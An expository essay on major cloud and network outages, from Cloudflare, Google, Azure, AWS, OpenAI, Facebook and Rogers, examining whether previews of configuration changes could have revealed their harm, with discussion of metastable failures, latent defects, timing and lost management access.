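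Google released the code slowly but the data that activated it almost instantly. The slow release gave little protection because the code did not run until that data arrived.

Someone reviewing the policy would have seen a record with a few empty fields. The blanks were a data error, so the change was less clearly "valid" than the one at Fastly, but blank fields do not normally stop a cloud from working. The harm came from code that had no error handling for them. The code also lacked a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn on the new function for a few internal projects first. In ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google says firmly that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, its test environment.

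Like CrowdStrike's outage, this one would have shown up in a preview that computed the change's effects, because running the real program with the new policy would have crashed it. A rule against blank fields could have caught the problem from the policy's text alone, but only if no legitimate policy leaves those fields empty.

Google's engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and switched off the faulty code, but the largest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. As the many copies of Service Control restarted there, they all queried the same database tables at once and overloaded them, which became a bigger obstacle than the bug. Google had not programmed the copies to wait for random intervals before trying again.

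### Azure Front Door: valid edits in the wrong sequence

Azure Front Door receives web traffic at Microsoft's sites around the world and passes it to services run by Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice to Microsoft 365 customers, dates the disruption from 15:45 UTC on 29 October 2025 to 00:05 the next day. Its preliminary explanation mentions only "a problematic configuration change" to part of Azure.

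Microsoft's later review traced the outage to a sequence of customer configuration changes, each valid. Two versions of the control plane software had processed different steps in the sequence. Together they generated metadata, the internal description of a customer's settings, that was incompatible with the servers carrying traffic. The incompatibility triggered a latent bug that crashed those servers.

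A preview of any one edit would not have shown the problem, which was visible only in operation. Customers would have seen only their own edits, and they could not know which version of Microsoft's software would process each one. A diff of the final settings would have omitted the order in which the edits arrived. Microsoft's tests before release did not cover every feature across two control plane versions. Its staged rollout included health checks, but servers crashed some minutes after loading the metadata, so the checks passed and the metadata went out worldwide.

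Front Door had failed in a related way 20 days earlier. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that a particular sequence of customer profile updates had also produced erroneous metadata then, through a bug unknown to Microsoft. Microsoft bypassed its own protection system while cleaning up the metadata, which then crashed servers in Europe and Africa. Front Door lost 26% of its traffic-carrying resources in those regions. Microsoft tightened its operating procedures afterwards. On 29 October the bad metadata passed through the protection system without anyone bypassing it, so stricter rules about using the system would not have prevented that outage.

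### Cloudflare: a permission and an off switch

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. To improve security, engineers were gradually making access rules more explicit, so that database users could see the underlying tables they already had access to. According to Cloudflare's postmortem, the permissions worked as intended.

Another program relied on the old behaviour. Every five minutes it queried the database for a list of features, the properties of a web request that Cloudflare's machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. In simplified form, the query was:

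```sql
SELECT name, type
FROM   system.columns
WHERE  table = 'http_requests_features'
```

The query specified a table but not a database. This made no difference under the old permissions, because only one database was visible. Under the new permissions, the query also returned duplicate columns from the underlying tables. The program wrote them all into the feature file, which Cloudflare sent to every machine on its network within minutes.

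The proxy, the program that customers' web traffic passes through, reserved memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200, so the code that loaded it returned an error. The code that called the loader could not handle the error, and the proxy stopped. Visitors to websites behind Cloudflare got error pages from 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not flow normally again until 14:30.

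To foresee the outage, an engineer approving the permission change would have had to know about a query in a different team's program, a missing condition in that query, and a limit in a third program, none of which was part of the change. Cloudflare also checked the feature file less strictly because it produced the file internally. The company has since promised to check such files as carefully as it checks customers' input.

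This outage is hard to classify. Loading the oversized file into one real proxy would have exposed the problem at once, but no person approved that file. The change someone did approve was to permissions, and previewing it would not have run the other team's query. On that basis, the outage was visible only in operation, although a rehearsal of the whole chain, from database to proxy, would have caught it.

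The outage of 5 December was shorter and had a simpler cause. A serious security hole had just been disclosed in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To protect customers, Cloudflare was gradually increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so engineers switched it off, using a configuration system that sends changes to the whole network in seconds.

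To switch off the tool, the system told the proxy to skip one rule. That rule was of a type called "execute", which runs a further set of rules and then collects their results. The code for collecting them worked roughly like this:

```lua
if rule.action == "execute" then
    rule.execute.results = find_results(rule.execute.index)
end
```

Normally, running the rule creates the object `rule.execute`. If the proxy skips the rule, the object doesn't exist, but the code still tries to use it because the rule's type has not changed. Every affected request returned an error. Cloudflare had used the same off switch many times, though never on a rule of this type, and the bug had gone unnoticed for years. The outage affected only customers who were on an older version of the proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. They accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic, and the outage lasted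 about 25 minutes.

The approver would have seen a request to disable an internal testing tool, which sounds safe. The off switch also had a reassuring record, but only with other types of rule. Sending one request through a test machine with the older proxy and the standard rules would have produced the error, so this outage counts as visible in computed effects.

### When an overload outlasts its cause

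Engineers can usually restore service after a latent defect of this kind by removing the setting that triggered it. Fastly's network began to recover nine minutes after the company identified the customer's configuration. But in a metastable failure, as defined in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), the overload persists after its trigger has gone because a feedback loop keeps the load above the system's capacity. The paper calls this loop a sustaining effect. While it lasts, the system is busy but completes very little useful work.

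The most common loop comes from retries. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. If a request fails, the program that sent it tries again up to twice. An engineer then takes half the servers offline for a minute:

1. Capacity falls to 500 requests a second, which is less than the 600 arriving, and some requests time out.
2. The senders try again. The retries add to the load, more requests time out, and the load climbs towards 1,800 a second.
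3. The engineer brings the servers back, and capacity returns to 1,000.
4. The load is still far above 1,000, so most requests continue to time out and the senders continue to retry.

The engineer has undone the change completely and the outage continues. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which this cannot happen:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \times w_C}$$

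Here $C_{\text{norm}}$ is the normal capacity, $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, two retries can triple the load and nothing reduces the capacity, so the threshold is 1,000 / 3, or about 333 requests a second. At 300 the service would always recover once the servers returned. At 600 it works well until a large enough disturbance overloads it, which the researchers call a vulnerable state.

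Companies run systems in this state on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache, a fast temporary store, answering 90% of requests, it can support 3,000. If the cache empties at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Requests then time out before their results reach the cache, so the cache stays empty. A plan for restarting the cache would list the restart but not the overload it could cause.

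### The loop at Twitter

Huang and colleagues had inside access to an example at Twitter, where the loop reduced capacity instead of adding load. It involved garbage collection, the process by which a running program finds and frees memory it no longer needs. Engineers were running a peak load test on a core service on a busy day, and the failure developed as follows:

1. The test sent a spike of requests, and a long queue formed.
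2. Each waiting request occupied memory, so garbage collection had more to search through and took longer.
3. Garbage collection used processor time that the service needed for handling requests, so the service slowed down.
4. Requests stayed in the system for longer, which lengthened the queue and led back to the second step.

The load peaked about 48 minutes into the test. Operators began turning requests away at 83 minutes and increased the number at 106. By then the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the share of successful requests was still falling. The service recovered only when the operators restarted it. Users hardly noticed because the operators were watching closely, but the failure happened in a mature, well-tuned service that had passed regular stress tests for years.

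To find out how sharp the boundary is, the researchers induced the retry version of the failure in MongoDB, a widely used database, on three small cloud servers. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly cut the processor time available to the main server:

| Cut in processor time | Length of cut | Normal load (requests a second) | Outcome |
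|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600. The database stayed in that state until the experiment ended, several minutes after the researchers restored full processor time.

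A difference of two percentage points or one second separated a brief slowdown from an outage that never ended. These figures apply only to this small installation, but they suggest how precise a preview would need to be. A load simulation would have to predict capacity, traffic and timing to within a few per cent, and a large service's traffic at the moment of the change depends partly on chance.

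The settings that control these loops also look harmless in a diff. In another of the experiments, on a website with a cache, raising the request timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable, but nobody would have noticed the difference under normal load. An engineer might reasonably lower the timeout to detect failures faster, and any harm would appear only in the next overload.

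Engineers have made such changes even just after an overload. After an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database in 2014, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying a central locking service instead of giving up, but Huang and colleagues argue that unlimited retries strengthen the loop. After an outage in 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to understand what had gone wrong. In the next outage, the logging made every failure take more work to process, which added to the overload.

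Metastable failures are fairly rare but severe. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21, including at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or code, and latent bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers. About 45% of the failures had more than one trigger. These cases are especially hard to preview because an approver normally examines one change at a time.

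### Microsoft 365 on 12 November 2026

Microsoft's largest outage of 2026 had three triggers and a latent defect. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Most users of Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, could not open their mailboxes, and parts of Teams, Copilot, SharePoint and other services also failed.

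The fault was in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online. The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to a Windows defect that existed only in a configuration Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows. Microsoft had introduced the defect months earlier. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), which covers the preliminary report of 15 November, traces it to a July update written specifically for these gateways.

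The defect caused lock contention. When parts of a program share data, each must obtain a lock before using it, while the others wait. As more of them compete for the same lock, the program spends more time waiting. On the gateways, this eventually exhausted the processor and memory, and the server stopped responding.

Microsoft had tested the July update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. More cores let more parts of a program run at once and compete for the lock. This made the newer, more powerful servers in production more vulnerable, even though testers often assume that software that works on a weak machine will work on a strong one. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, which must have made it look safe.

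On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the number of gateways in service, Teams traffic had shifted onto the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and believes the gateways would have coped with it without the defect.

The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report refers to planned maintenance. The difference matters for approvals because people schedule maintenance and can postpone it. With 14% of the gateways gone, each of the others would carry about 16% more traffic than usual. A person reviewing the maintenance plan would have had little reason to object to such a modest increase.

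Automatic rerouting then spread the failure. When a gateway stopped responding, the service moved its traffic to healthy gateways elsewhere in the world. They had the same defect, and the extra load pushed them towards the same limit. Constantin, citing the preliminary account, reports that within two hours the outage reached its lowest point, with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive. If all the traffic had kept coming, the remaining servers would have faced about five times their normal share. Rerouting works well when one server has a hardware fault, but it spreads the overload when every server has the same weakness.

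The July update was too old for engineers to undo with their usual tools, so they wrote a new update that restored the earlier Windows code. They had to restart each affected server before and after installing it, and traffic that had built up in the meantime overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back.

It is debatable whether this was a metastable failure in the strict sense, because Huang and colleagues insist that the root cause of such a failure is not a specific bug, while Microsoft says the outage needed one. Otherwise the case fits well, since the gateways stayed down after two of the three triggers were gone. Teams had moved its traffic off the gateways and partly recovered before Exchange Online did, and the North American peak must have passed during the night. Huang and colleagues also include latent bugs among the triggers in their survey and list lock contention among the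 effects that can sustain an overload. The most reasonable reading is that the defect made the gateways far more vulnerable than Microsoft realised, and that rerouting and waiting traffic then kept them overloaded.

Unlike the other five outages, this one was not set off by a single approval. A preview of the maintenance would have shown fewer servers, and a preview of the traffic shift would have shown more load on the gateways. Even a simulation of both at peak hours would have predicted success unless its model included a defect that nobody had found.

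### Are these really configuration failures?

Many engineers would call all six outages software bugs. The lasting repairs were mostly in code. Fastly fixed its program, Microsoft replaced the faulty Windows code, and Google's program had lacked error handling. After such a repair, the setting that brought down the network is harmless. It also seems unfair to blame a configuration preview for missing a bug in the program that reads the configuration, since nobody designed the preview to test that program. For a team deciding what to fix to prevent a repeat of the same outage, "software bug" is the more useful label.

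The person approving a change has to judge whether applying it now is safe. Fastly's faulty software ran for 27 days without causing an outage, until a customer changed a setting. Google's ran for two weeks. If an approver had rejected the policy with the blank fields, Google Cloud would have kept working that day, even with the faulty code. The approver has to decide before anyone knows which component is to blame, and users lose the service whichever one it is.

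This reply seems right, but it does not help the approver much. Any change might trigger a bug that nobody knows about. At a company that changes its configuration as often as Meta does, an approver who refused changes for that reason would have to refuse all of them. Nothing in the diffs at Fastly and Cloudflare indicated that these changes were riskier than the thousands that had gone through safely, so approving them was reasonable, even though the result was bad. The approvers could judge whether each setting was correct, but they had no evidence about how it would interact with the software that would read it.

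Tests can sometimes find such bugs in advance. The ctests that Sun and colleagues built caught most of the failures of this kind in their study. Similar tests that ran the real program would very probably have caught Google's crash and Cloudflare's December crash. They would have been much less likely to catch the Front Door failure, where the order of the edits mattered, or the Microsoft 365 failure, where the tests would also have needed the right hardware and load.

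The objection is strongest for Microsoft 365. Postponing the maintenance might have prevented the outage on 12 November, but the defect would have remained in the gateways until some other busy day. Even so, leaving out every outage that involved a latent defect would inflate any estimate of how well previews work, because it would remove many of the outages that previews are least able to catch.

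## How do delay and timing hide the harm?

A preview compares a system before a change and immediately after it. That is enough when the damage is immediate, as it was when Cloudflare reordered its routing policy in June 2022. But some changes have no effect for weeks, cause failures only after a cache has emptied, or go wrong only if two programs act in a particular order. Fastly's outage came from a dormant bug in its software. Configuration errors can also lie dormant, and another edit or a certain date may be enough to trigger them.

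### An error that waits for another change

Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a popular public DNS resolver, which looks up domain names for people's devices. The company announces the resolver's addresses from data centres worldwide. Some of Cloudflare's other services may run only in certain regions, because customers have rules about where their data goes. Each service therefore has a "service topology", which specifies the locations that should receive its traffic.

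Two changes made 38 days apart caused the resolver's outage (Cloudflare, 2025). On 6 June 2025, engineers were preparing a topology for a future regional service and accidentally included the resolver's addresses. Nobody was using the new service yet, so no route changed and no alert fired. On 14 July, engineers attached a test location to the same unused service. The location was offline, but the edit triggered a worldwide refresh of the routes, which put the June error into effect. The resolver's topology shrank from every location to the one that was offline, and Cloudflare's data centres stopped announcing the resolver's addresses.

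The outage lasted 62 minutes and made almost the whole internet unavailable for many users. Undoing the change restored about 77% of the traffic quickly. The rest took longer because about 23% of the servers had already removed the resolver's addresses from their settings.

Several engineers had reviewed the release. The July change added an offline test location to a service that nobody used, which looked very safe, and the error was in lines that the diff did not touch. Simulating the routes in July would have shown 1.1.1.1 disappearing everywhere, but the same simulation in June would have shown no effect. The outage counts as visible in computed effects because the July change triggered it. If the June change were graded instead, the outage would count as visible in the text, because that diff contained the stray reference to the resolver.

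A preview could catch this kind of error earlier by calculating the routes twice, once as they are now and once as if the unused service were live. The second calculation would have shown the resolver's addresses moving. This works when the next step is obvious, such as switching on a service that engineers are still building, but no tool can test every edit somebody might make later.

### Defaults and grace periods that run out

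Google's sign-in outage of 14 December 2020 happened without a second edit. Google was moving its User ID Service, which holds an identifier for every Google account and handles sign-in credentials, to a new quota system. According to the company's incident report, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), engineers registered the service with the new system in October but left parts of the old one in place, and those parts reported the service's usage as 0.

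The quota system had a grace period before it enforced its limits, so nothing happened at first. When the period ended, the system reduced the service's quota, and the account database could no longer save updates. Most of its data soon counted as outdated. The service rejects outdated data for security reasons, so people could not sign in to Gmail, YouTube or anything else that needed a Google account. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* reports that the outage lasted 47 minutes. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case of one service reporting no load.

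An ordinary preview in October would have shown a registration with no immediate effect. A preview that simulated the system through the end of the grace period could have shown the quota falling, since it needed only the reported usage and the quota system's rules. The outage therefore counts as visible in computed effects. Google had at least six weeks between the change and the outage to find the mistake, but the grace period could help only if someone received a warning before it ended.

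UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost its systems about a year after the mistake that caused the loss. It had about 615,000 members and $124 billion in assets, according to Capital Brief's *Google accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription*. In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a group of machines reserved for one customer) for UniSuper. They followed the company's control procedures but left one field blank, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The system defaulted to a fixed one-year term, which nobody involved knew about, and scheduled the private cloud for deletion when the term ended.

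UniSuper received no notice of the deletion because Google's system warned customers only about deletions they had requested. UniSuper's services began to fail on 3 May 2024. IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) reports that they were fully back by 15 May. The headline overstates the damage, since Google deleted one of UniSuper's several private clouds, not its account. Backups in the same region survived and helped Google and UniSuper rebuild.

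Amazon's Seoul outage also involved a bad default, but there an expert could have spotted the missing minimum. Here even an expert would have seen only an empty box. The system did know the default, however, so a plan could have printed it. The result might have looked like this invented example:

```
+ private_cloud "pension-fund"
    machines   = 12
    term       = 1 year    (default, field left blank)
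    on_expiry  = delete    (default)

Scheduled effects:
    in 365 days: delete private_cloud "pension-fund" and its data
```

The last line would have alarmed almost anyone, so the harm in the UniSuper outage also counts as visible in computed effects. Printing every default would hide the dangerous one among thousands of others, so a tool could list only defaults that delete something, switch something off or lower a limit.

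Other tools are unlikely to detect a bad default later. CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, can compare a customer's configuration with the live system. But according to env0's *CloudFormation drift detection explained*, it usually ignores a default that the customer never wrote down.

A date shown once at approval is also easy to forget over a year. Treating the deletion as a new change, with its own preview and approval shortly before it happens, would be safer. Google has moved partly in this direction. Customers now set up these environments themselves, and iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that they would get a warning if one were ever due for deletion.

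### Caches that keep a broken system working

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI released a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements from its machines, to make its systems more reliable. It took down ChatGPT, the Sora video generator and the interface that outside developers use. OpenAI runs hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, each with its own control plane. The telemetry service's configuration caused every machine in a cluster to send demanding requests to that control plane. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* gives this timeline, in Pacific time:

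| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December | Engineers deploy the service to a staging cluster, where it works as expected |
| 11 December, 2:23 p.m. | Engineers merge the change, which starts the deployment |
| 2:51 p.m. | The rollout to all clusters begins |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers notice minor problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The rollout reaches the last cluster |
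| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The disruption is at its worst |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

Elsewhere in the same postmortem, OpenAI puts the deployment at 3:12 p.m., which is hard to reconcile with the start of the rollout at 2:51.

The staging test passed because the harm depended on cluster size. Every machine sent the requests, and each request took more work to handle in a larger cluster. If that work grows in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number. A production cluster 100 times as large as the staging cluster would then face 10,000 times the load. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes, but it says the failure affected only clusters above a certain size. Before the release, engineers checked processor and memory use in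 every cluster because they were worried that the new service would take resources from running programs, but they did not check the load on the control plane.

Caches then hid the failure during the rollout. Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, which in Kubernetes depends on the control plane. Each machine kept recent DNS answers in a cache, so programs could still reach each other after the control plane had failed. The cached answers expired over about 20 minutes, while the rollout continued. Monitoring during the rollout covered the health of OpenAI's services, which still looked good, but did not adequately cover the health of the clusters. Once the caches were empty, every program needed fresh answers, which put even more load on the control plane.

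Engineers knew the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They simultaneously shrank clusters, blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface, and gave the control plane more servers. Eventually they regained enough access to delete the service.

This outage counts as visible only in operation, though it is a borderline case. Testing the real program in staging revealed no problem, and only a cluster of roughly production size would have reproduced the overload. Still, engineers could have counted the requests in staging and estimated the load they would create in the largest cluster. A preview could include such an estimate for any program that runs on every machine.

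A preview helps less with the caches. It could list how long cached answers last, but it would be more useful to make each stage of the rollout wait longer than that. OpenAI's whole rollout took 29 minutes. If it had paused for half an hour after the first large cluster, the failure would probably have appeared there before reaching the others. Microsoft's health checks on Azure Front Door also ended too soon.

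### Two programs in an unlucky order

DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many other Amazon services depend on. On 19 October 2025, its DNS name in Amazon's Northern Virginia region (us-east-1) stopped returning any addresses. Two programs manage that name, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests, should receive traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plans to each of the service's DNS names, and Amazon runs three copies of it so that the work continues if one fails.

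Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides a machine-made transcript of a talk about the outage by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team. With Howard's illustrative plan numbers, and with the Enactors called A and B, the failure went roughly like this:

1. Enactor A takes plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the last plan applied. It is, so A starts updating the DNS names one by one.
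2. To update a name, an Enactor needs a lock, so that only one works on it at a time. A fails to get the lock several times in a row, which is very unusual, and falls far behind.
3. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 to all the names and begins deleting plans that are much older than 145.
4. A finally gets the lock for the main name and applies plan 110, which replaces plan 145. A's check from the first step is now out of date, and A doesn't repeat it.
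5. B's clean-up reaches plan 110 and deletes it for being so old. The main name now has no addresses.
6. The Enactors cannot repair the damage. Every update must also save the current plan for a possible rollback, and the current plan no longer exists, so every update fails.

Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because DNS caches also store the result that a name has no address. Other Amazon services in the region did not fully recover until 2:20 p.m., partly because the system that manages Amazon's physical servers got stuck in a loop of timeouts and retries, much like the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues describe.

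The tally of twenty leaves out this outage because no one had made a change. The Planner and the Enactors were doing routine work, which they do all day without anyone's approval. The outage still matters for previews because a preview of any single step would have been correct. Plan 110 was good when the Planner wrote it, and deleting very old plans is sensible. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that Amazon had added the extra Enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the rollback record to make the system more reliable.

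Ordinary tests are also poor at finding such errors. Howard says that a test could run a million times without producing the order of steps that causes the failure. A model checker is better suited because it works through every possible order of steps in a simplified description of the system. The computer scientist Murat Demirbas builds such a description in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). An early version treated an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted step, so the failure could not occur. When Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the model produced a sequence that deleted the active plan. A preview that treats a change as happening all at once would miss the failure for the same reason.

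Amazon built its own model after the outage and found that the original design was sound. Small later changes had introduced the error, so a model made only at the design stage would have missed it. To be useful, a model has to match the code as it changes. Howard's team used Amazon's AI assistant, Q, to compare the model with the program running in production, and Q found the differences that mattered along with some that didn't. Repeating A's check in the same step that changed the DNS record would have been a simpler protection in this case.

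### Plans that go out of date before anyone applies them

A person's approval can go stale, just as Enactor A's check did. If an engineer approves a plan on Friday and a colleague applies it on Monday, other changes over the weekend may have made the plan wrong.

Terraform can detect some of these changes. It numbers each new version of its record of the system, as apparentlymart explains in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. A saved plan contains the number of the version it is based on. If the latest number is different when someone applies the plan, Terraform rejects it with the error "Saved plan is stale".

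This check is too strict because any new version of Terraform's record makes the plan stale, even if the update had nothing to do with the resources in the plan. It is also too lenient because the version number tracks only the record, not the live system. If someone changes a server by hand, the number stays the same until Terraform next updates the record, so the old plan still passes.

Finding out what has changed is also awkward. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a 2021 thread on the same forum, a user asked why their plan had become stale after a couple of days. Terraform had no direct way to compare two plans, so the suggested workaround was to save the old plan and a new one as text and compare them.

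CloudFormation's standard preview has a larger gap. It compares the new configuration with the last one the customer deployed, so it misses drift, which means changes made outside the tool. Suppose the last configuration specified four servers, and an engineer raised the number to eight by hand during a busy night. A colleague who doesn't know this then edits the configuration from four to six. The preview shows an increase of two servers, but deploying the change would remove two.

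In November 2025, Amazon introduced a preview that also reads the live system, so it would show a reduction from eight to six. AWS (2025) calls this a three-way comparison and advises customers to correct the configuration and create a new preview if the first shows that the change would accidentally overwrite something. But the preview can go out of date while it waits for approval. The obvious remedy is to recalculate it immediately before execution and stop if the result differs from what the person approved. On a busy system, this will require many repeat approvals unless the tool can filter out differences that don't matter.

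### Changing settings in a running program

Even an up-to-date preview can be wrong about a program that is already running. Many programs read their settings when they start, but databases and web servers often accept new values without a restart and may use different code to do so. In *Understanding and Detecting On-the-Fly Configuration Bugs*, Wang, Jia and colleagues studied 75 bugs of this kind in five widely used programs. The new value was valid in 66 of them (88%).

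One bug was in Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. An administrator could limit buffered output to "64mb". If Redis read this value at startup, it set the limit to 64 megabytes, or 67,108,864 bytes. If the administrator set the same value while Redis was running, different code ignored the letters and set the limit to 64 bytes. A diff, a schema check and a plan would all have shown "64mb".

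In 59% of the cases, the software behaved wrongly without a crash, hang or memory leak to alert anyone. The database PostgreSQL, for instance, kept using an old value after a user had deleted the setting to return to the default. An administrator who saw no change would reasonably conclude that the edit was harmless, but the default would take effect at the next restart, perhaps months later. These percentages cover only bugs that people reported, so quiet failures may be even more common.

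Sun and colleagues' ctests would miss many such bugs because they do not change a setting partway through a test. Wang and colleagues built a tool called Parachute that runs a test once with the new value set from the start and once with it introduced partway through. The results should match, apart from legitimate delays. Parachute caught 42 of 56 known bugs and found 13 new ones, 11 of which developers had confirmed or fixed. Of the known bugs, it caught 31 of the 33 in which the program failed to load or pass on the new value correctly, but only 11 of the 23 in which the program had the right value and then mishandled it.

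A preview could borrow this method for important settings, or at least show the value the running program will use, which would have exposed the 64-byte limit. A preview would not help with the six bugs in the study that depended on the exact moment of the update. In one of these, MySQL checked that a block of memory was still available and then read from it. If an administrator reduced the database's memory between those two steps, MySQL read memory it had already released, though the same reduction would have been safe a moment earlier or later.

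## What happens when a change cuts off the engineers who must undo it?

People who approve changes to live systems rarely ask for proof that a change is harmless, because they expect to reverse a bad one quickly, and usually they can. Fastly's engineers, for instance, restored most of their network by disabling one customer's setting. A canary release also relies on someone being able to withdraw the faulty version.

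To reverse a change, engineers need management access, the connection they or their tools use to inspect and repair machines. That connection often runs over the same network as users' traffic. When it does, a change that breaks the network also cuts off the engineers who need to fix it. Something similar happened at OpenAI in December 2024, when an overloaded control plane kept engineers from removing the program that was overloading it. Some operators therefore keep out-of-band access, which is management access over a separate network. Engineers at Google Cloud, Facebook, Rogers and Optus have all struggled to reach their own equipment during outages, and at Facebook the out-of-band access failed too.

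### Google Cloud: repair tools on a congested network

On 2 June 2019, Google's automation software began a maintenance event at one location and listed the jobs to stop there. The list included groups of machines that ran the network's control plane and, because of a bug, control-plane jobs in other locations. Two normally harmless settings then let the software stop them all.

Google had designed its network to "fail static", or keep using its existing routes for a while, but this lasted only several minutes (Google Cloud, 2019). The affected locations then lost the BGP routes between them, and the remaining links became congested. A preview of the list, with each job's location, would have shown that the control plane was about to stop in several places at once, so this outage counts as visible in computed effects.

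Google's engineers received an alert two minutes after the failure began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, but their debugging tools had to compete with users' traffic for the congested links. Google's backup plans for this situation included sending engineers to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic. Those plans took time, and the engineers did not find the cause until 1:01 p.m.

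Halting the automation did not restore the network, because the configuration data was lost when every copy of the control plane stopped in several locations. Engineers had to rebuild it. They began distributing the new configuration at 14:03, capacity started to return at 15:19, and service was fully restored at 16:10. Better access would have helped engineers find the cause sooner, but rebuilding the configuration would still have taken hours. Google planned to store the configuration so that it would survive such a shutdown, and expected this to cut recovery time by an order of magnitude.

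### Facebook: both ways in failed

During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, Facebook ran a command meant to assess the available capacity of its backbone, the private network between its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

As a safeguard, Facebook had set its DNS servers, which were in smaller facilities closer to users, to withdraw their BGP routes if they could not reach the data centres, since that normally indicates a bad connection. When the backbone went down, the servers withdrew their routes even though they were still running. Nobody outside could look up Facebook's addresses, and many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate also stopped working.

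The engineers' normal and out-of-band connections to the data centres were both down, and Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band one failed. It sent people to the data centres, where strict security delayed their entry and then their work, because Facebook uses routers that are hard to modify even with physical access. Only then could engineers confirm the cause and restore the backbone. Facebook considers the delay acceptable in exchange for better security during the rest of the year. That seems reasonable, but it makes a working remote connection more important.

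After restoring the backbone, engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches. The engineers drew on experience from drills in which Facebook takes a whole data centre or region offline, though none of those drills had simulated the loss of the backbone.

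Facebook gave no clock times, so we cannot tell how many hours engineers spent getting in and how many they spent on the fault. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and ended that evening. It also quotes Fred Cohen, a security consultant, who argued that "no single act should have this level of consequence", whatever bugs the audit tool had.

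Facebook has not published the command, but its audit tool was meant to catch such mistakes. A working version would presumably have predicted the disconnection, so the outage counts as one that a preview of the command's computed effects would have shown.

### Rogers: a low-risk change in the sixth phase

Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, lost its mobile and fixed networks across the country on 8 July 2022, leaving more than 12 million customers without service. Canada's telecoms regulator published an independent investigation of the outage, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

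At 4:43 a.m., staff cleaning up configuration files deleted a filter from a distribution router, which links local networks to the core. The filter had restricted which routes the router copied from BGP into Rogers' internal routing protocol. Without it, the company's standard configuration let through the full internet routing table. Core equipment began failing within two minutes. Rogers had set no limit on how many routes a core router would accept, and by 4:58 the routes had exceeded the memory of every core router.

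The diff would have shown the deleted filter, and an engineer who knew the standard configuration could have predicted the flood. This outage therefore counts as visible in the text of the change.

Rogers' process reduced scrutiny of that text. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the start of the project "High" risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating after earlier successes, first to "Medium" and then, for the sixth phase, to "Low". The deletion therefore went ahead without extra scrutiny, approval from higher levels or a laboratory test. Xona Partners found that this went against industry norms, which call for laboratory testing of any such routing change.

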